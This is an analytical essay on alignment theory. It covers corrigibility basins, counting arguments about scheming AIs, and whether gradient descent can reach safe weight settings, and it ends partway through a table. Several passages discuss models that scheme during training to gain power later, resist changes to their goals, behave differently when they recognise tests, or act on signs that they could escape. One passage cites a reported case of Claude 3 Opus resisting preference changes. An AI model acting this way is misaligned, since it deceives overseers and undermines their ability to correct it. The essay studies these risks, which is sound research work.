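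Larger networks ended closer to the minimum, and their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. RobertM objects that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, which makes it a poor model of an AI that competently pursues the wrong goal. The experiment also shows that the measure-zero claim restricts training very little, since the larger networks followed the optimiser's path closely for most of its length even though none of the networks is likely to be an exact optimiser.

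Averaging repeated attempts reduces the scatter. Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged the probabilities within groups of up to 32 answers. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the third row of the table, averaging nine answers would cut the variance from 0.18 to 0.02 and the error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. Averaging works for questions but often not for actions in the world, because an agent may be unable to undo and repeat them.

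Successful training could give a model a stable bad goal if the training objective is itself wrong. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. They expect the second part to dominate in capable models whose developers specify the objective badly.

*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) argues that a single score hides different causes of failure. An agent may lose track of a safety instruction during a long task, never look for the relevant information, or understand the situation and choose badly. Repeating the instruction just before the decision should fix only the first kind. The post predicts that the first kind is the most common but does not test this.

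In reply to RobertM's post, Hägele's team conceded that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. They also accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead. The experiments support the narrow conclusion that these models' outcomes varied more on longer tasks. They don't settle whether the models had stable goals, because an agent can hold one goal throughout and still produce varying outcomes.

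### Which policies count as goal-directed

Every policy is optimal for some reward function, so optimality alone can't show that a policy is coherent. If all rewards are zero, every policy is optimal. Even without such ties, any policy that always takes the same action in a given state is the only optimal one under a reward of 1 for the actions it takes and 0 for all others. A definition of coherence therefore has to depend on how many reward functions a policy is optimal for, or how simple those functions are.

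Researchers have proposed measuring a policy's coherence by comparing two ways of drawing policies at random. The first picks an action at random in every state. The second draws a reward function at random and takes its optimal policy. A policy's coherence is the probability that the second method produces it, divided by the probability that the first does.

For example, suppose an agent is in room X or room Y, can stay or switch at each step, and gets a reward that depends only on which room it is in. There are four policies, so the first method produces each with probability 1/4. If the rewards for the two rooms come from the same continuous distribution, the optimal policy is to go to the better room and stay there.

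| Policy | Random actions | Random rewards | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to X and stay | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Go to Y and stay | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Stay wherever it starts | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch at every step | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The last two policies are optimal only if the rooms tie, which has probability zero. This measure therefore distinguishes policies that head for a destination from those that ignore the agent's location.

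In larger environments the second probability is hard to calculate, because very few reward functions favour any particular policy. Researchers instead trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If both kinds are equally common and the classifier gives a policy probability $p$ of having come from a reward function, the estimated coherence is $p/(1-p)$.

They tried this on 10,000 random environments with ten states, four actions and a discount rate of 0.9. In half of them the policy was optimal for a random reward function, usually one with many zeros, and in the other half it was random. The most informative feature was the number of states in which the policy stayed put for good, followed by the number of onward routes from the states it reached, and then the distance it travelled before settling into a loop. Combining features improved accuracy by only about one to four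 percentage points, and a neural network did no better than logistic regression.

These results suggest that goal-directed policies have recognisable features in small worlds. But the score depends on the chosen distribution over reward functions, and nobody can yet compute it for a large language model. It also doesn't distinguish good goals from bad ones, since a policy that goes to X scores the same as one that goes to Y.

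### Attractors and basins

A goal that a system pursues coherently now may still be unstable, because further training or self-modification may change it. We can model each round of change as a map $f$ from the system's current goal $x$ to its next one. A goal is an *attractor* if $f$ leaves it unchanged and all goals that start close enough to it stay close and converge to it as $f$ is applied repeatedly. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of all starting goals that converge to it.

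If $f$ is continuous, this basin is an open set. By definition, the basin includes some ball around the attractor, and any starting point in the basin enters that ball after some number $n$ of rounds. Applying $f$ $n$ times is also a continuous map, so all points close enough to that starting point also enter the ball after $n$ rounds and then converge to the attractor.

The argument fails if a goal attracts from one side only. Under the map $f(x) = x - x^2$, every starting point from 0 to 1 converges to 0, but a start at $-0.01$ moves away and never returns. The set of starting points that converge has positive length, yet a system at 0 has no margin for negative perturbations.

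Let $x$ be the error in a system's goal along one dimension, so $x = 0$ is the intended goal. The next table shows what happens to an initial error of 0.1 under three rules.

| Effect of each round | Error after ten rounds | Starting errors that converge to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the error | 0.0001 | All |
| Leaves the error unchanged | 0.1 | Only 0 |
| Doubles the error | 102.4 | Only 0 |

The intended goal is a single point under all three rules, so it has measure zero. Its basin is the whole line under the first rule but only a single point under the other two. A goal can therefore have measure zero in the space of goals and still be where almost every starting point ends up. Halving also keeps new errors from building up. If each round adds an error of up to 0.01, the total settles at no more than 0.02, whereas doubling would amplify each error.

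Real goals can be wrong in many ways at once, and a basin of attraction exists only if errors shrink in every direction. If one kind of error halves each round and another doubles, only systems with exactly none of the second kind converge, and they form a line in the plane of possible errors.

### The case for a broad basin

Christiano (2017), in a post also titled *Corrigibility*, argues that corrigible systems have this kind of basin. He imagines an agent that acts on its best estimate of its overseer's short-term preferences, which include staying informed and being able to correct the agent. Most agents would build successors that share their own preferences, mistakes included, so a distortion would persist or grow. A corrigible agent would instead try to give its successor the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows them only approximately, it knows that the overseer would want the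 approximation to improve. Christiano compares such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam.

The argument requires the agent to start out close enough, and Christiano thinks this is feasible. An agent needs only a rough model of people to predict that they want the off switch to work and don't want to be misled, and a more capable agent should predict this better. He contrasts this with an agent that accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values, which could become an adversary if its values differed slightly.

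Christiano grants that some small changes in the space of possible minds would push an agent out of the basin, and proposes designing agents so that the *likely* changes keep them inside it. His basin is therefore broad relative to a probability distribution over changes, and he doesn't claim that it contains every mind within some distance of the agent. He also concedes that corrigibility learned from data could fail in unfamiliar situations, and suggests adversarial training to address this.

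Critics of the idea argue that a system could drift in many directions. If there were 1,000 directions and errors in each had an independent 99 per cent chance of shrinking, they would shrink in all of them only about once in 23,000 cases. Defenders reply that the directions are not independent, because a single disposition to seek correction could counter many kinds of drift. They add that training and self-modification probably move a system in relatively few directions.

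Max Harms proposes making corrigibility a model's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes a model whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it. Harms excludes other goals because they give an agent motives to resist correction. He also considers corrigibility much simpler than human values, and so easier to train into a model. An agent that is nearly corrigible should then help its developers fix what is still wrong.

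Harms has since found a serious error in his formal definition of this goal. The definition measured people's power using two sets of values drawn at random, and treated the second set as the values people hold. It calculated how much better outcomes were, judged by the first set, when people acted on the first set than when they acted on the second. An agent could therefore raise its score by making outcomes terrible whenever people acted on the values they hold, which is what they normally do. A system that reliably corrected itself towards this definition would have been heading for disaster. Harms has discarded the formula but still favours the strategy. He now also warns that a system may behave almost corrigibly even though no small change to its weights would make it fully corrigible.

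Jeremy Gillen, who helped change Harms's mind, expects developers to fix the faults they can observe and then run out of evidence (*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, 2025). He compares them to engineers who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but must guarantee that it will survive an ocean storm ten years later. The storm stands for the period after an AI system has run many research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives. Training against each observed fault may remove its cause or only teach the system to pass the test.

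In terms of the one-dimensional map, only the visible part of the error shrinks. If a system starts with a visible error of 0.4 and a hidden error of 0.1, ten rounds of halving reduce the visible error to 0.0004 and leave the hidden one at 0.1. The system would look almost perfect in tests. Gillen agrees that better interpretability tools and better theories of training would help somewhat, but he thinks this route to corrigible advanced AI will almost certainly fail. He reached this estimate by imagining specific flaws that tests would miss, and he admits that this method is open to bias.

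### The argument that corrigibility is unnatural

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger objection. They call corrigibility "anti-natural" because they think it conflicts with the reasoning that makes an agent capable. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) reproduces part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they make this argument.

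They first argue that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep it. An AI that wants as many titanium cubes as possible expects fewer cubes if its developers give it a different aim, so it has a reason to prevent the change. This resembles the middle row of the table of maps, in which each goal stays the same and a near miss remains a near miss. They then argue that solving hard problems means finding unexpected plans and getting round obstacles, including the developers' safeguards. Developers could try to make an exception for attempts at correction, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect an exception to be more fragile than a uniform disposition. Training a system to be both very capable and very corrigible would then probably destroy one property or both.

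They also draw on years of failed attempts to write down a simple agent that lets people change its goal, including formal models of shutdown preferences. They take the difficulties in these models as a sign of worse ones in real systems. Critics answer that the models assume agents maximise expected utility, an assumption that describes people, animals and language models poorly.

Evidence from existing models is also disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences. A commenter on the reproduced text replies that models of similar capability often did not behave this way in a follow-up study, which suggests that greater capability alone does not produce resistance. Another commenter answers that frontier models can recognise such tests, so their behaviour during tests is a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere.

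### What the correction process would have to do

Both sides agree that a system with almost any goal would resist changes to that goal, but Christiano and Harms propose corrigibility as an exception. The two sides disagree about whether a system's departures from corrigibility would shrink or grow as the system changes.

Defenders of the claim that the basin is broad would have to show that correction shrinks errors in every direction in which training and self-modification are likely to push the system, including directions that tests don't measure. They would also have to show that errors keep shrinking as the system becomes more capable, since ten rounds that halve an error followed by ten that double it leave the error where it began. Finally, they would have to show that no single round, such as a large jump in capability, carries the system outside the basin.

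Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that capability training makes shrinking errors persist or grow, even in a system that starts out wanting correction. The claim that most goals resist change doesn't establish this, and neither do the failed formal models. Those failures are better evidence that nobody knows how to specify a corrigible agent than that training cannot produce one.

Researchers could test for a basin directly by training a model to ignore 8 per cent of corrections, letting it help train its successor, and repeating this for several generations. A rate that fell from 8 to 4 to 2 per cent would suggest a basin, while a constant or rising rate would count against one. Testing each generation in situations it had not been trained on would partly address Gillen's objection, and repeating the experiment with stronger models would test the effect of capability. In an October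 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms said that essentially no one had yet tested his proposal, and that there were no benchmarks or training runs to report.

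## Counting arguments and the choice of measure

Until someone runs those experiments, researchers have to predict by argument which goal training will produce. A common argument counts the possibilities:

1. Many different goals would lead a system to perform well in training.
2. Only a few of them are goals the developers intended.
3. Training doesn't favour the intended goals over the others.
4. Training will therefore probably produce a goal that nobody intended.

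Proponents often leave the third premise unstated, and most of the dispute is about it.

### Carlsmith's argument about schemers

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) applies the argument to *schemers*, AI systems that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode (one attempt at a task). A model that isn't scheming will score well only if it values gold coins, something that nearly always accompanies them, or the reward itself. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, and would still collect coins because doing well in training helps it gain power. If scheming is a good strategy, many more goals lead to high scores with scheming than without it, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

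This version counts only the models that remain after training eliminates every model with a low score. The *strict counting argument*, as Carlsmith calls it, then treats each of these models as equally likely. He doesn't rely on it, because schemers and non-schemers may differ in ways that affect training. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one but Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants is a poor guide to where he will eat.

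Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is good reason to think that training avoids them all. He calls this argument "unprincipled and informal". Drawing on this and other arguments, he estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that standard training of an advanced, goal-directed model that understands its situation would produce a schemer.

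Even if schemers vastly outnumber non-schemers among possible models, that might not determine what training produces. Most arrangements of car parts aren't a working car, but factories build cars reliably because they don't arrange the parts at random. Carlsmith imagines $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If one step of gradient descent can halve the set of candidates, 100 such steps would cancel that advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

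Those steps help only if training selects against schemers because of something other than their scores, since the argument is only about schemers that score as well as other models. Carlsmith's main hope is that scheming requires extra reasoning, which takes time and computation that a model could otherwise use for the task.

### Bertrand's chords

To count models or goals, we first have to decide what makes two of them different, and if the set of goals is infinite, we also have to choose a measure. A problem that the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889 shows how much the choice of measure matters. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle.

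- **Random endpoints.** Pick two random points on the circle and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The chord is longer than a side if the second point lies on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
- **Random distance from the centre.** Pick a random radius and a random point on it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side if the point is less than halfway out, so the probability is 1/2.
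- **Random midpoint.** Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint lies within a smaller circle of half the radius. The smaller circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method uses a uniform distribution, but over a different quantity. "A random chord" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to draw it. If a machine drew the chords, the question would have a definite answer, and we could find it by studying the machine.

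"A random system that fits the training data" is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose ten people are entitled to shut a system down, but training covers requests from only one of them, an engineer, and the system learns to obey her. The table shows how often a randomly drawn system that obeys the engineer also obeys the other nine.

| Space | How the draw works | Obeys all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Every combination of ten yes-or-no responses is equally likely | 0.2% |
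| Goals | "Obey everyone" and "obey only the engineer" are equally likely | 50% |
| Programs | Coin flips write the code: 00 means "obey everyone", 01 means "obey only the engineer", and 1 introduces nine separate responses for the other people | 25% |
| Parameters | The system obeys a person if a shared weight plus that person's own weight is positive; all weights come from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 | 18% |
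| Parameters | The same, but the shared weight has standard deviation 10 | 88% |

The 0.2 per cent is 1/512, because 512 functions obey the engineer and only one of them obeys everyone. The 18 per cent comes from drawing the weights at random. The system obeys everyone if the shared weight is larger than the negatives of all ten personal weights. These eleven numbers have the same distribution, so the shared weight is the largest with probability 1/11. Half of all draws obey the engineer, so 2/11 of those obey everyone. When the shared weight varies more widely, it usually determines all ten responses by itself.

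None of these draws is more neutral than the others. The orbit theorem on shutdown also depends on a choice of measure, since it gives every permutation of a reward function equal weight.

### The overfitting parallel

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that the same reasoning leads to a prediction we know is false. A network *overfits* if it matches its training data without learning a pattern that holds for new data. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new data. Many more functions therefore overfit than generalise, so by the counting argument, training should nearly always produce overfitting.

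Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are $19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}$ functions from problems to sums. About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ of these functions get every training problem right. Of those, only about one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$ also gets more than half of the other problems right. The trained network nevertheless generalised to new problems.

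Networks can overfit, so an inability to overfit can't explain why they generalise. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that score almost perfectly on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Wider networks can compute even more overfitting functions than narrow ones, but they usually generalise better.

Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no known reason to favour any of them. It works for dice because manufacturers design them to land on each face equally often. If we apply it to a die's final orientation instead, it predicts that dice will often come to rest on a corner. If we divide the outcomes into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the principle gives every event a probability of 50 per cent.

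One could defend counting goals but reject counting functions. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying indifference only to the variables that explain the others. If a network stored its goal in a separate "slot" whose contents determined all its behaviour, the goal would be such a variable. Belrose and Pope doubt that networks will work this way, because training a whole network for a task usually gives better results than assembling it from reusable parts. They regard goals as descriptions of patterns in behaviour. Carlsmith replied that goals do explain some human actions, as when someone buys a plane ticket because she wants to go to New York. If future models plan similarly, it will be hard to treat their goals as mere descriptions.

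Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent. The overfitting parallel can't support such a low figure. It shows that what most functions do is a poor guide to what training produces, but the failure of one argument for scheming isn't evidence that scheming is rare. Some of their other evidence is more direct. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes little, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it detects subtle signs that it could escape.

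Carlsmith replies to the parallel by returning to the example of Bob, who this time went golfing last week although his town has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. We learn that he likes golf, but almost nothing about where he eats. Similarly, training's avoidance of overfitting is evidence against scheming only if the bias that prevents overfitting also works against schemers. If that bias is a preference for simplicity, it might favour them. Good scores on new problems don't rule out scheming either, because a competent schemer would score as well as an honest model.

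### Counting implementations

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, objected that the overfitting parallel relies on counting functions when it should count programs. Suppose the training data are points on a straight line. Only one function matches the whole line, while countless others pass through the same points but differ elsewhere. But many different programs compute the line, since a program can contain any amount of code that does nothing. A program that memorises each point separately needs more of its code for the task, which leaves less room for unused code and so allows fewer variants.

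If all programs are 30 bits long and a rule needs only 10 of those bits, the other 20 can take any values, so $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ programs implement the rule. Only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ programs implement a rule that needs 20 bits, so the simpler rule has 1,024 times as many implementations. Counting all programs equally therefore weights each rule by $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the length of its shortest description in bits. (Rules with several short descriptions get somewhat more.) The *universal prior*, a theoretical measure that Hubinger used in his reply, extends this idea to programs of unlimited length by choosing each bit with a fair coin.

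Belrose and Pope wrote that gradient descent does nothing like sampling functions uniformly, and Hubinger agreed that counting functions is unsound. They still disagreed about counting programs. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Hubinger said he would be happy to count weight settings instead, but that nobody understood them well enough to do it effectively.

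One of the essay's authors proposed weighting the settings by the distribution that developers use to initialise networks. Hubinger also accepted this kind of measure but warned that it is hard to connect to high-level properties such as deception. The author who proposed it would not call the result a counting argument, because it doesn't rely on indifference.

That last disagreement is mostly about words. More importantly, nobody in the exchange estimated what share of the initialisation distribution corresponds to schemers that fit the training data. Even with such an estimate, one could predict the outcome of training only if gradient descent chose among well-fitting networks roughly in proportion to their initial probability. Hubinger himself expected more from experiments than from theory.

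### Weighting goals by simplicity

A goal that takes 10 more bits to describe than another gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight, whether the two take 10 and 20 bits or 1,000 and 1,010. The next table shows this comparison for an intended goal and its rivals, assuming they all fit the training data equally well.

| Intended goal | Rivals | Intended goal's share, plain count | Intended goal's share, weighted by $2^{-L}$ |
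|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 100 goals of 30 bits | 1% | 91% |
| 20 bits | 10,000 goals of 30 bits | 0.01% | 9% |
| 30 bits | 1 goal of 20 bits | 50% | 0.1% |

If training favors simpler goals, an intended goal can win even when unintended ones far outnumber it, but a single simpler rival can also make it almost certain to lose. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay therefore calls the counting and simplicity arguments "two sides of the same coin". In his example, a specification that reads "the goal is helpfulness" is longer than one that stops after "the goal is". If the shorter one takes its goal from whatever bits come next in memory, the goal could be anything. The simplest way to specify a goal may then be to leave it to chance, which usually produces an unintended one.

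Description lengths also depend on the language. Switching languages changes any length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. But a translator can easily be thousands of bits long, so a language with a short word for the intended goal could reverse a 10-bit difference.

For neural networks, the Levin bound limits the probability that randomly initialised weights compute a function $f$ to roughly $2^{-K(f)}$ times a constant, where $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest program for $f$. This is only an upper limit, so a simple function may still be improbable. Carlsmith also suspects that the bound is nearly trivial, because any distribution provides a short code for whatever it makes probable. He finds the bound less informative than the experimental evidence that random weights favour simple functions.

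A bias towards simplicity could favor scheming because many goals can motivate it, including some very simple ones. Carlsmith estimates this advantage for a model with $2^{50}$ concepts that could serve as goals. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own label, so pointing to a typical non-schemer's goal takes at most about 50 bits more than pointing to the simplest schemer's goal. At one parameter per bit, the schemer needs at most about 50 fewer parameters out of a trillion, which Carlsmith considers a very small advantage.

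Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how the bias works. If simple goals help only by leaving more parameters free for other tasks, 50 parameters hardly matter. If training selects goals in proportion to $2^{-L}$, a 50-bit advantage multiplies the odds by about $10^{15}$. Carlsmith doesn't assume training selects goals this way.

He also doubts one prediction of a very strong bias. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins should end up with that goal. It seems more likely that concepts used often in training become easier to adopt as goals. That would favour schemers whose goals resemble the training task, but it would also favour the intended goal.

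### Whether friendly goals are rare under every measure

The choice of measure may matter less if all reasonable measures agree. In an online exchange in May 2026, one participant argued that friendly goals get a tiny share of almost any measure unless someone builds very specific information into that measure. He considered all possible weight settings of a very large transformer. Some would produce a superintelligent system, but he expected only an extremely small fraction of those systems to be friendly.

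His opponent called this "a counting argument about counting arguments". The claim that almost all measures make friendly goals rare requires a measure over measures, which raises Bertrand's problem again. This reply is correct but not very reassuring, because no one in the exchange offered a natural measure, defined without reference to people, under which friendly goals are common.

The opponent's other reply was stronger. He suggested that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small fraction would produce one with legs. Yet evolution has produced legs in many species, because it selects for bodies that can move. A trait that is extremely rare among the possibilities can therefore be common among the results of a particular selection process. He added that nobody knows how hard it would be to build a selection process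 that reliably produces systems that don't kill people.

Training a language model also supplies specific information of the kind the first participant had in mind, because the data are mostly human writing. A model can learn what people value without adopting those values, so the data don't guarantee a friendly goal, but they do make a uniform draw of weights a poor starting point for an estimate. The first participant largely accepted this. In numbers he made up for illustration, a random superintelligent network had a one in $10^{9999}$ chance of being friendly, which pretraining raised to around 20 per cent and later training to perhaps 50. He thought almost all the work lay in understanding those later steps. His opponent granted that counting provides some evidence.

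The game CoinRun provides a small example of training producing the intended goal even though far more unintended goals fit the data. Agents had learned to run to the end of a level instead of seeking the coin. According to another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, moving the coin to random positions in just a couple of per cent of training levels fixed the problem. An astronomical number of strange goals would also have fitted the new training data, but the agents learned to seek the coin. However, these agents were far too simple to scheme. A model that understood its training could collect the coin in every level in pursuit of another goal, and moving the coin would not reveal that goal.

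## What gradient descent can reach

Training follows the slope of the loss instead of sampling at random, so it can get arbitrarily close to a set of measure zero from every starting point.

Suppose a network has three weights, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and its loss is $x^2+y^2$. The loss is zero only when $x$ and $y$ are both zero, so the solutions form a line in three-dimensional space, with codimension two and no volume. The gradient is $(2x, 2y, 0)$. With a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent subtracts $0.2x$ from $x$ and $0.2y$ from $y$, which multiplies both by 0.8 and does not change $z$. Since $0.8^{20} \approx 0.0115$, about 1 per cent of the distance to the line remains after 20 steps. From a start at $(3, 4, 7)$, the distance falls from 5 to about 0.058.

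A higher codimension of the solution set hardly slows gradient descent. If the loss is the sum of the squares of 100 weights, each initially between $-1$ and 1, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 gets within 0.01 of the solution in at most 31 steps. A uniform random draw from the same range gets that close with a probability of less than one in $10^{269}$.

### Yao's theorem on training paths

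Yao argued that safe networks have measure zero, and although his proof of that fails, he has a further theorem about training. It holds that a typical smooth training path never meets a sufficiently thin safe set. If $n$ is the number of weights, the theorem rests on three axioms:

1. The safe set has a dimension below $n-1$.
2. The starting weights come from a distribution with a density.
3. Almost every training path that starts outside the safe set stays outside it at all later times.

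The first two axioms imply that training almost surely starts outside the safe set, and the third supplies the rest of the conclusion. Yao justifies the third axiom with transversality theory, which studies how curves and surfaces cross. A curve has one dimension, so a typical curve drawn without regard to a set misses it if the set has codimension greater than one. For example, a random straight line in space almost never hits a given other line. But gradient descent on $x^2+y^2$ moves toward the line of solutions, because the loss is the squared distance to that line.

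The theorem also concerns meeting the safe set, which is different from converging to it. With infinitely small steps, $x$ and $y$ in the example shrink in proportion to $e^{-2t}$, where $t$ is the training time. They never equal zero, so no path that starts away from the line meets it, as the theorem implies. Yet every path converges to the line and comes within any given tolerance of it in finite time. The conclusion of Yao's proof sketch, that training "will almost surely fail to find" the safe set, therefore doesn't follow.

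The third axiom is false for some losses. Let $r$ be the distance to the line and $r^{3/2}$ the loss. With infinitely small steps, the square root of $r$ falls at a constant rate of 0.75, so a path that starts at a distance of 1 reaches the line after a time of 4/3. The path is smooth in Yao's sense, and every starting point leads to the line.

Yao also estimates that finding the safe set of a network with a million weights would take about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ sampled starting points. He makes a similar argument about gradient descent, saying it would take an exponential number of one-dimensional paths to fill the space. But training doesn't need to fill the space if the loss slopes towards the target.

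Yao's picture is right, however, when the loss does not depend on the property that matters. If safety in the example also required $z=0$, gradient descent would leave $z$ at its starting value and miss the safe set with probability one. Yao also argues that training for capability undermines safety because the gradients for the two generally point in opposing directions. His reason, an unproven conjecture about typical tasks, is that capability rewards broad patterns while safety depends on sharp exceptions.

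Training can satisfy both objectives even where their gradients conflict, but only if their solution sets overlap. Let the capability loss be $(x+y-1)^2$ and the safety loss $x^2$. At the point $(0.5, 0)$, a gradient step on the capability loss raises $x$, while a step on the safety loss lowers it. Gradient descent on the sum still converges to $(0, 1)$, where both losses are zero. If the capability loss were $(x-1)^2$ instead, no weights would satisfy both objectives, and training would settle on the compromise $x=0.5$.

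### The dimension of the zero-loss set

The line of solutions in the example is typical of networks with more weights than training examples. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, considered a network with $n$ weights, one output and $d$ training examples, where $n > d$. She proved that the zero-loss set is generically either empty or a smooth surface of dimension $n-d$. "Generically" means that the result may require an arbitrarily small change to the training labels.

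Each of the $d$ training examples contributes one equation, setting the network's output equal to the label. If these equations are independent at every solution, the set of solutions has codimension $d$. By Sard's theorem, a standard result about smooth functions, they are independent for almost every list of labels. A network with a million weights and 10,000 training examples thus has a zero-loss set of 990,000 dimensions, which still has measure zero in the space of weights.

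The theorem assumes distinct inputs, a smooth activation function and a loss such as the sum of squared errors. To show that the zero-loss set isn't empty, Cooper also assumes a feedforward network whose last hidden layer has at least $d$ units, with an activation function resembling a smoothed ReLU. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) conjectures that solutions also exist in the much narrower networks people use in practice.

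The theorem mostly does not apply to language models. Their pretraining data usually contain far more words than the model has weights, and their usual loss, $-\ln p$, never reaches zero at finite weights. The theorem is more relevant, as an idealisation, to fine-tuning on a few thousand examples.

Cooper also notes that at a solution where the equations are independent, the loss curves upwards in $d$ directions and has zero curvature in the other $n-d$. In the three-weight example, $d$ is 2 and the flat direction is $z$. Gradient descent removes the error in the curved directions and barely moves along the flat ones.

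### Why training avoids saddle points

Some other sets of measure zero are almost impossible for gradient descent to reach. A *strict saddle* is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) proved that gradient descent from a random start converges to any given strict saddle with probability zero.

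One of their examples is the loss $\tfrac12x^2 + \tfrac14y^4 - \tfrac12y^2$, which has minima at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ and a strict saddle at the origin. With small steps, gradient descent converges to the saddle if it starts with $y=0$, because the $y$-component of the gradient is zero there. If $y$ starts at one millionth and the step size is 0.1, $y$ grows by about 10 per cent per step and gets halfway to a minimum after roughly 140 steps.

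The proof shows that, near a strict saddle, the points that converge to it lie on a surface with zero volume. With a small enough step size, each step of gradient descent is a smooth map with a smooth inverse, so the starting points that reach this surface after any given number of steps also have measure zero. The set of all such starting points is the union of these sets over every possible number of steps, and a countable union of measure-zero sets has measure zero.

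The saddle and the line of solutions both have measure zero, but gradient descent reaches the line from every starting point and the saddle from almost none.

The saddle theorem has four main assumptions:

- **A smooth loss.** It must have continuous second derivatives.
- **A limit on curvature.** The gradient may change by at most some constant $L$ per unit of distance. The loss $(ab-1)^2$ of a two-weight network already violates this, because its curvature along $a$ is $2b^2$, so the argument needs training to keep the weights in a bounded region.
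- **Small steps.** The step size must be below $1/L$. Schaeffer and McCalla (2019), in *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points*, raised this limit to $2/L$ under a further condition on the curvature.
- **A random start.** The distribution of starting weights must have a density.

Step size matters because a large step can jump onto a saddle. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (2025) gives a function on which one particular step size sends every starting point more than 2 units from the origin directly to a strict saddle.

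Lee and colleagues' result covers all the saddles only when there are countably many. Networks can have uncountably many saddles, connected in continuous sets, and *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extends the result to these. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2020) proves a similar result for stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step.

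Training that avoids strict saddles may still end at a local minimum with a high loss, or at a saddle with no downward curvature, such as the origin for the loss $(abc-1)^2$. For linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) uses saddle avoidance to prove convergence to a global minimum from almost every starting point.

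### When the loss does not choose

Even if gradient descent were guaranteed to reach zero loss, the main difficulty for alignment would remain. The direct translator, which reports what the system knows, and the human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, can both have zero loss.

Suppose that in the three-weight example, positive values of $z$ produce the translator, which reports honestly, and negative values produce the simulator. Gradient descent never changes $z$, so its initial sign determines the outcome. If the initial $z$ is drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, half of all runs produce the translator. If earlier training has moved the centre to 2, with a standard deviation of 1, 97.7 per cent do. In both cases, honesty is neither generic nor measure-zero.

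In real networks the flat directions curve and cross, so the final weights depend on the initial weights in a complicated way. One simplifying assumption, called the *volume hypothesis*, is that training reaches each kind of solution in proportion to the volume of parameter space it occupies. Exact solutions have no volume, so the comparison has to use the volume of the networks that come close to them.

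### The volume law

*Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how this volume shrinks as the tolerance does. Let $V(e)$ be the volume of the weight settings near a solution whose loss is within $e$ of the minimum. For small $e$,

$$V(e) \approx c\, e^{\lambda} \left(\ln \tfrac{1}{e}\right)^{m-1}.$$

Here $c$ is a positive constant, $\lambda$ is the *local learning coefficient*, and $m$, the multiplicity, is a positive integer. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains that $\lambda$ is half the number of weights if the data determine every weight, and that each free direction lowers it. A lower $\lambda$ means the volume shrinks more slowly.

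The next table compares three losses on the square where $x$ and $y$ run from $-1$ to 1, with $e = 0.000001$.

| Loss | Exact solutions | $\lambda$ | $m$ | Area within $e$ of zero loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
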